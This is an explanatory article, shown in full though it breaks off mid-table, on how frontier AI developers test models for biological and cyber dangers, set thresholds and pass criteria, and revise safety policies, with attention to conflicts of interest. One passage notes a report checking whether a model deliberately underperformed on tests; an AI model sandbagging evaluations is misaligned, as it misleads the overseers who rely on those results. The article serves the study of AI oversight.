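# Self-evaluation of risk by frontier AI developers

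## How a developer decides that a model is safe enough to release

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing a new model, the company runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid's computers. The company usually also writes the rules for interpreting the results. It publishes those rules in a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

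METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to test their models for severe risks and to publish a framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in its December 2025 update of *Common Elements*. Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had none for six signatories, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. California and the European Union have since made parts of these commitments a legal duty for the largest developers.

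### One model, from training to release

While training a new model, a developer may worry that it could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer's staff first write down who might want such a weapon, what that person lacks today, and which of the missing pieces the model could supply. Developers call this threat modelling, and it determines what they test for.

OpenAI sets out its safety rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. The model must have a plausible path to causing the harm, and the capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions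 of dollars in damage. It must also be possible only with frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list and moved nuclear weapons to a category for further study. It has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy new laws, but describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

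Next the developer sets a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without a human. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold similar to High, at significant help for people with a basic technical background.

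These thresholds describe real-world events, such as what a person with an undergraduate degree could accomplish, but a test produces only a score. The developer therefore has to choose tests that stand in for the event, partly on the basis of cost. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, describes the usual options. The cheapest is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already cleared. If the new model does worse on the same biology questions, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. A more demanding test checks whether the model can supply a bottleneck skill, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, without which experts think an amateur would fail. The most expensive option is a simulation in which novices work through a stand-in for part of the weapons process, some with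 the model and some without, and the developer compares how often each group succeeds.

Inexpensive tests eventually become saturated, meaning that scores are so high that the tests no longer show whether models are below a threshold. If last year's model answered 95 of 100 biology questions correctly and this year's answers 97, the new score cannot show that this year's model is below the threshold. It also does not prove that the model is dangerous, since answering questions is easier than making a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out a capability, but that a high score on them does not establish that the model has it.

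The imaginary developer writes 100 harder questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and the model answers 38 correctly. The staff then give it a search engine, let it try each question ten times, and swap in a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. It now answers 57 correctly. Using tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training to bring out the most a model can do in a test is called elicitation. OpenAI commits to using its strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to let the public download the model, it also tries retraining the model for the dangerous task. Even then, it treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

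Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and it happens even at careful companies. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its policy change log that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026).

Whether 57 is a good or a bad result depends on the pass criterion, which is the result or argument that a developer accepts as showing that a model is below a threshold or safe to release. If the developer had decided beforehand that anything under 50 was acceptable, the model would pass with 38 and fail with 57. OpenAI sets such levels in advance for its automated tests and calls them "indicative thresholds", but it does not base its decision on them alone. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, applies what OpenAI's framework calls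 "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. The committee can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a trial with novices.

Anthropic relies less on fixed scores. Its policy calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, because the company does not think it can specify in advance which evaluations will decide the question. It concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It is also harder for outsiders to tell that an argument has failed than that a score has crossed a threshold, because they have to understand the argument and have the evidence.

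If the trial with novices is inconclusive, the developer may treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI reports having done with models for which it could not rule this out. The developer then needs safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous answers, account monitoring, and perhaps access for vetted users only. It must again decide how to measure how well each safeguard works, what level is good enough, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, finds that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

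Finally, the developer releases the model and publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card or model report), which describes the tests and their results. OpenAI promises to include the scope of the testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property. Readers normally get the system card at launch, after the company has decided to release the model.

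### Four jobs, mostly in the same hands

The developer in this story wrote the standard, ran the tests, judged the results and decided on release. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic show who does each of these four jobs at a leading company.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The company; its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
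| Running the tests | Company staff, with outside testers where the company thinks a model warrants them | Company specialists, who also draft the risk report, with some tests by outside parties |
| Judging the results | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Deciding on release | Company leadership, which can accept or reject the group's advice; a board committee oversees the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the trust |

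The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic employee responsible for carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its board members. The board and the trust must approve a risk report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

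Such a table can be hard to fill in for other developers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read all twelve published frameworks and found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Five large developers have since published or updated fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some of them still lack clear decision authority. It can also be unclear whether a developer still has a testing team. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

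The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate the people who assess a model from those who build it. This protects the testers from pressure by colleagues whose work they assess, though both teams still answer to the same executives.

### Conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they have to make a judgement and stand to gain or lose by the result. A judge who owns shares in the defendant company has a conflict of interest, however honest the judge may be, and has to leave the case even if nobody has proved bias. A frontier developer judging its own model is in a comparable position, because a finding of danger can delay a product, add to its cost or stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

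The conflict can affect each of the four jobs in a different way. Whoever writes the standard chooses which dangers count, how high to set the threshold and when to revise the standard. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had a good reason, since nobody had yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, but this also means that the company plans to revise the rule just before it becomes burdensome.

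During testing, the conflict of interest affects how much effort the developer puts into eliciting the model's capabilities. Elicitation has no natural end, and another week of it may raise a score from 38 to 57 but will rarely lower it. A team with a launch date therefore has a reason to stop early, and can do so without faking anything. The conflict can probably influence the judging of results most, because a score near the threshold or an ambiguous trial can honestly be interpreted in more than one way, and the evaluator knows which interpretation the company would prefer. The conflict is obvious in the release decision, where the same executives weigh the company's revenue against the remaining risk, which falls mostly on other people.

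Anthropic's own staff, who hold all four jobs, could not meet the reasonable rules that the company sets for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Those reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue.

### The case for developer-led testing

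Developers nevertheless have good reasons to do most of the testing themselves, the first of which is access. A serious test requires a version of the model that does not refuse, and often the model's written reasoning. Some thresholds apply before a model is finished, when only the developer has it. Others concern the developer itself. One of Anthropic's depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, which is difficult to judge without knowing what goes on inside the company.

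The skill needed to test models is also scarce. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, and it wanted to know how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for biological or cyber attacks. It did the retraining itself, asked outside experts to criticise the method, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run such an experiment. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to dispute for work on this scale. The claim is weaker for a set of questions or a trial with novices, which an outside laboratory could run if it had the model and the money.

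Secrecy matters because a good biological test contains much of what a weapon-maker would need to know. OpenAI's questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. Giving more groups the questions, or a model that answers them freely, increases the risk of a leak. Speed matters because companies now release models often, and an outsider who first sees a model shortly before launch has little time for elicitation. Insiders also struggle to find enough time. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic ran a round of evaluations three days late so that its staff could improve the elicitation, then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

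The last argument is that liability gives a company its own reason to find the danger first, because it would face the lawsuits and lose the customers after a disaster. Developers do sometimes reach findings that delay their work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run while it strengthened its monitoring. On 1 September, it judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become the first of its models to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But liability works less well for the largest harms, because any damage beyond what a company could ever pay does not weigh on its decision.

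These arguments make a strong case for letting developers run tests, but a much weaker one for giving them the other three jobs. Technical skill helps in writing a sensible threshold, and liability gives some reason to trust a decision on release. Neither is a reason for the company that wants to sell the model to also choose the pass criterion and make the final judgement on whether the model has met it. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should probably govern all frontier developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate. For now it describes outside review of its own risk reports as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews exist.

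## How three companies test for biological and cyber dangers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test whether new models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and publish results. They word their thresholds differently, choose different tests, compare models with different groups of people, and accept different kinds of evidence as a pass. A reader therefore has to check whether the companies tested for the same thing before comparing how dangerous their models are.

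### Thresholds for biological weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a threshold for help with known kinds of weapons. OpenAI's High level concerns help to novices, and Anthropic's CB-1 concerns help to people with a basic technical background. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to attackers with low to medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale.

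These definitions overlap, but OpenAI and Anthropic define the attacker by skill, while Google defines the attacker by resources. An attacker may have only one of these, such as a rich cult whose members are novices in biology or a gifted graduate student with no money. Google's definition also depends on expected harm, so the company has to estimate how many people would try and how often they would succeed, which no test of a model can measure.

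The measured benefit of a model also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. If a trial instead compares novices who have the model with novices who have today's internet, the baseline changes over time because the internet is now full of AI. The measured benefit can then shrink from one year to the next even as the models improve.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold for new weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold requires that the model functionally replace rare expert talent, which the company regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. OpenAI's Critical level covers models that enable an expert to develop a new threat or that need no human. A model that made a skilled, well-funded team much faster, but could not replace its best scientist, would not meet CB-2. Whether it would count as Critical depends on what OpenAI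 means by "enable".

A similar real case arose in June 2026, when Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so CB-2 judgments from June and November may not use quite the same threshold. Anthropic again found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

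### The evidence behind the biological verdicts

Anthropic's main evidence on CB-2 comes from people working with the model. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders then scored the participants' reports.

Mythos 5.2 helped a great deal on some measures. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in the time without it. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Since 16 hours is two working days, the 15-day estimate suggests that a team worked roughly seven times as fast with Mythos 5.2. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for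 feasibility. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated how new its ideas were and cited largely irrelevant literature.

The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's poor judgement, which makes sense if CB-2 is about replacing a rare expert. The 15 days are an estimate, since no comparison group did the work without the model and participants are poor judges of what they could have done alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher result would have changed its mind. He called such judgements "a function of vibes", though he added that they usually lead to good decisions.

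MCNAIR, a group that assessed the public evidence for the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, found that the verdict depended mostly on trials in which experts and non-experts probed the model for dangerous help. Such trials are small, and an outsider cannot rerun one by downloading a set of questions. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR could find was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2026 with Opus 4.8.

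OpenAI has relied more on automated tests with an expert baseline, which is the score human specialists achieve on the same questions. For its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, it asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures they had used, and wrote questions about what could go wrong in them. Twelve other experts then answered the questions. OpenAI took the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. Using the median expert's score would have set a lower limit, and a model scoring between the two would have failed instead of passed.

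Another weakness of expert baselines is that models overtake them. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, compared models with human experts on publicly described multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. Models had mostly scored below the experts in early 2023, but two years later they clearly exceeded them on most of the tests, many of which were saturated. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses, still had plenty of room for higher scores. Yet OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on it, while expert virologists had averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. Once a model outperforms experts, a developer that wants to argue that the model is safe has to explain why knowing more than an expert is not enough to make a weapon.

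Google made this kind of argument for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It found that the model gave accurate and sometimes usable information, but generally not instructions that were new, complete or detailed enough to help an attacker with modest resources significantly. Google therefore concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level. This is a reasonable way to apply the threshold, but experts have to judge what counts as "complete enough", just as they have to judge what counts as "feasible" in Anthropic's trial.

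### Cyberattacks

OpenAI has the most explicit cyber threshold of the three. It rates a model Critical if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws (security flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI published this definition in its account of how it assessed Astra.

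Based on test results and expert opinion, OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that its next model was Critical. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. OpenAI released the new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, given the right tools and access, and announced stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The threshold leaves room for judgement, since someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system must be, and OpenAI chose the higher rating.

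At the time of its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google set its critical level for cyber risk at help with high-impact cyberattacks that would add expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches that level. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the hard challenges in Google's older set of cyber tests, but it solved none in a newer, harder set from start to finish. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level. The older results alone would make the model seem much closer to that level than the newer results would. The newer set is more informative because the older one was close to saturation, but Google chose both sets and decided how much weight to give each.

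Anthropic's August risk report reportedly leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, which describe how a catastrophe might happen and form the basis of the report. The company's system cards make a similar division. The card for Mythos 5.2 covers biological threats in a chapter on evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and cyber in a separate chapter. Anthropic still tests for cyber dangers. It reported in June that Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks, far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

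A developer can reasonably treat cyber as a special case, because the same skill that lets an attacker find a flaw lets a defender repair it. Defenders benefit much less in the case of biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to weigh the benefits of cyber capabilities to defenders. The Forum, of which all three companies are members, also described an emerging industry consensus on core cyber thresholds. Any such consensus has not led the three companies to organise their assessments in the same way.

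Anthropic has safeguards against cyber misuse even though its core threat models leave out cyber. It sells the same underlying model as Fable, which is widely available, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is directly available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A user who wants help with a cyberattack may therefore meet much the same obstacles at Anthropic as at OpenAI. But OpenAI stated in advance which level of cyber capability would require a stronger response, so outsiders could ask whether Astra had reached it and whether OpenAI had kept its word. Anthropic set no such threshold, so outsiders can only ask whether its precautions seem sensible.

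The companies also disagree about whether manipulation is a core danger. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists harmful manipulation in its table of contents as a misuse risk at the same level as biology and cyber, and gives it about 15 pages, compared with seven for cyber. OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 covers malicious influence campaigns under AI agent safety, again outside the chapter on its scaling policy.

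| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Meaningful help for a person with a basic technical background (CB-1) | Meaningful help for a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 (High) | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| New biological weapons | Functionally replaces rare expert talent (CB-2) | Enables an expert, or does the whole job itself (Critical) | No separate level in the 2025 report |
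| Biological verdict | Mythos 5.1: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached, with some uncertainty | GPT-5 (2025): treated as High | Gemini 3 Pro (2025): not reached |
| Place of cyber | Separate chapter, outside the scaling policy evaluations | Core category with High and Critical levels | Core category with an alert threshold and a critical level |
| Cyber verdict | Test results without a level comparable to OpenAI's | GPT-6 Astra: Critical | Gemini 3 Pro (2025): critical level not reached |

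### How the number of attempts changes a result

Two companies that used the same questions and the same limit could still reach opposite verdicts if they allowed different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. If the developer allows one attempt per task, the model scores about 20%. If the developer allows ten and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the model fails a task only if all ten attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the model scores about 89%.

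With a limit of 50%, the same model passes easily under one protocol and fails badly under the other. It takes only four attempts to turn the pass into a fail, because the score is 49% with three attempts and 59% with four.

The average alone is not enough to convert one company's one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score comparable to another's. An average of 20% on one attempt is compatible with anything from 20% to 89% on ten. The 89% figure assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves 20 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 80, ten attempts still give 20%. Readers need the results for each task to narrow the range.

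Whether a model should be scored on one attempt or many depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can run an exploit against a copy of the target and see at once whether it works, so many attempts take little more effort than one. A novice with ten different answers about a failed laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which is right, and testing each one could take weeks. The score from many attempts is therefore realistic for the hacker, but it overstates the danger from the novice unless the model can recognise its best answer. A developer could also submit the answer the model gives most often, which can score higher or lower than a single attempt.

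The number of attempts also affects comparisons with people. If the experts answered each question once and the model had ten tries, a higher score for the model would be weak evidence that it was more capable. Tools, time limits and refusals raise similar problems. So do design choices in trials with human participants, because researchers differ about who counts as a novice, what the control group may use and how to score a partly correct plan. These details can be enough to reverse a test's conclusion, so a published percentage is hard to interpret without them.

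### How well the companies report their tests

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) examined whether leading developers' safety disclosures contained enough detail for outsiders to judge the risks. They checked whether each company had tested its model both before and after adding mitigations, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. They found that companies rarely reported both, that methods were not standardised, and that results were often too vague to inform policy.

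Tests run before and after mitigation can each mislead without the other. Suppose a model answers 80% of dangerous questions before mitigation and 2% afterwards. An ordinary user would get answers to 2% of them, but a user who finds a way around the refusals, or a thief who steals the model, would get something closer to 80%. If the company publishes only the lower figure, readers cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it, but they also need that figure to judge whether the safeguards work.

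Another group consulted experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies to develop a reporting standard called STREAM, at first for chemical and biological tests. A developer that follows it explains which threat a test is relevant to, how it built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, how the model and any human baseline performed, and how the results led to its conclusion. Outsiders can also use the standard as a checklist. Even a very detailed report may not let anyone repeat the tests, because they may involve private questions, tools or versions of the model, but readers can see whether the developer's reasoning is coherent.

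In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He accused the companies of reporting strong results on tests of dangerous capabilities and then declaring the model safe without explaining how both could be true. OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on most of the biology tests in its report, but OpenAI did not explain how it knew that o3 was still below the threshold. Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores or saying what result would have been worrying. Anthropic had judged its smaller model, Sonnet 4, to be below the threshold without fully explaining how. Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies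 were drawing out too little of their models' abilities in testing, and sharing too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

The companies can answer part of this criticism. A full account of why a model fails at a step in making a weapon would show an attacker which step needs outside help, so some of the reasoning must stay private. An unsupported conclusion may also be correct, and by the end of 2026 no one had shown that o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a novice the help that the thresholds describe. But secrecy does not explain every omission, because a company can state how many attempts it allowed, how experts scored, or what result would have counted as a fail without revealing anything about biology.

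Later reports are more detailed. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on threat models, elicitation in cyber tests, and testing by outsiders in biology, cyber and manipulation. It covers the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards in different chapters, much as Bowen and colleagues had asked. Its biology chapter covers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately did badly in them. Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a kind of disclosure that Bowen and colleagues found to be rare. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and added results on updated alignment tests three weeks after the launch.

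The pass criterion has improved least. In November 2026, Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have triggered CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. Stein-Perlman had made almost the same complaint about all three companies 17 months earlier. This time the critic agreed with the company's verdict, so the objection is harder to dismiss as a disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

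### Precautionary decisions and a gap in the safeguards

Two decisions in 2025 suggest that developers do not always interpret uncertain results in their own favour. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which requires stronger protections against misuse and theft, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic later called this a precaution, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons.

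Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes a range of biological tests, including an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% (±13 percentage points), while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13), about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would remain acceptable if scores with the model were up to 2.8 times as high, and that a ratio of five or more would add significant risk.

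Opus 4 passed on the central estimate, but the trial was too imprecise to settle the matter. Given the margins of error on both scores, the improvement could be as small as 1.3 times or as large as 6.3 times. Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit and applied the stronger safeguards, though a company that wanted to avoid them could have relied on the central estimate alone. Sonnet 4 showed an improvement of about 1.7 times, and Anthropic released it under its ordinary safeguards.

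OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards required at that level. It did the same for GPT-5 a month later.

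These decisions count in favour of developer-led testing, because both companies added safeguards that their published results did not strictly require. They were also easier than decisions that may come later. Anthropic and OpenAI could still release their products with the safeguards, whereas OpenAI's Critical level can require a halt in development. Anthropic has also responded to uncertainty in different ways. In 2025 it treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In 2026 it said it was unsure about CB-2 but concluded that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. The later decisions may well be right, since the models already had the safeguards for CB-1 and the trials revealed serious weaknesses. Still, an outsider cannot predict from the 2025 decision how much doubt Anthropic will accept in the next one.

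Once a company treats a model as dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on whether the safeguards work. Classifiers are an important part of Anthropic's safeguards. These separate AI programs check requests and answers and block those that appear to concern weapons. In August 2026, Anthropic reportedly disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers' coverage. It deserves credit for making this public, since outsiders have few ways to discover such a gap and the admission was bound to embarrass a company that markets itself on safety. But the gap lasted longer than the time between several of its major releases, and any decision it made in that period on the assumption of full coverage was based on a mistake that its own checks had not caught.

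## Anthropic's rewriting of its own safety policy

When Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy still included the company's promise to stop if it could not make a dangerous model safe. Anthropic withdrew that promise nine months later. Outsiders can follow the change closely because the company keeps old versions of the policy online and gives a reason for most revisions.

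### How the policy worked before 2026

The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level, it had to pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures.

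Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, recalls in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that he wanted them to act as "forcing functions". A company that may not train its next model until certain safeguards exist has a strong reason to build them quickly.

Anthropic reports that its safety policy worked in part. It developed classifiers against biological misuse to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. This mostly failed because its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where saturated biology tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory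 trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

Anthropic revised its rules several times in these years, tightening some and loosening others. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a checkpoint that led only to more testing and preparation. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, and a revision in March 2025 added one for helping state weapons programmes. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards,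 and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, splits the company's safety measures into two lists. One contains measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its earlier duty to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did, is now on the industry list.

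The lists differ most for AI that can dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a model should make a strong argument that neither a top-tier state nor the developer's own chief executive could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour, and report on its progress.

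Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments". Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model beyond the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

Public goals can prompt safety work even without the threat of a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic reported success in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic already had a technical plan for the goal when it chose it, and it graded the result itself.

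### The company's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes the remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Anthropic made this argument at more length, saying that if one developer paused while others with weak safeguards carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

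Anthropic gave two further reasons: the American government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. A report by RAND, a research institute, had described its highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

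These are serious reasons, and a lone pause might indeed achieve little if several rivals were close behind. But they amount to Anthropic learning that keeping its promise could be harder, and achieve less, than it had hoped, not that the models were less dangerous than expected or that the old safeguards were unnecessary.

Karnofsky wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to accept a commercially devastating slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe the company made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

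The precautionary decision on Opus 4 supports Karnofsky, but the pressure would have been greatest at the higher thresholds, where a finding of danger might have required something the company could not build. He is also judging his own employer, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* pointed out that he stands to gain from the company's success through his wife. "Reasonable" is also a weak standard when the evidence is so ambiguous that honest experts could defend either verdict, because pressure could influence every close call without producing a plainly wrong one.

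If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, a better argument for version 3.0 than the one about competitors is that a company that no longer has to stop when it finds danger has less reason to avoid finding it. Consistent with this, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed, in a share-sale filing on 10 November 2026, that it had met its AI research threshold. But the admission was easier to make because it had fewer consequences.

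### The moving threshold for AI research

Anthropic introduced this threshold in 2024 because AI that improves AI could bring every other danger before the company was prepared for it. By July 2026, Anthropic had changed the threshold's definition four times.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
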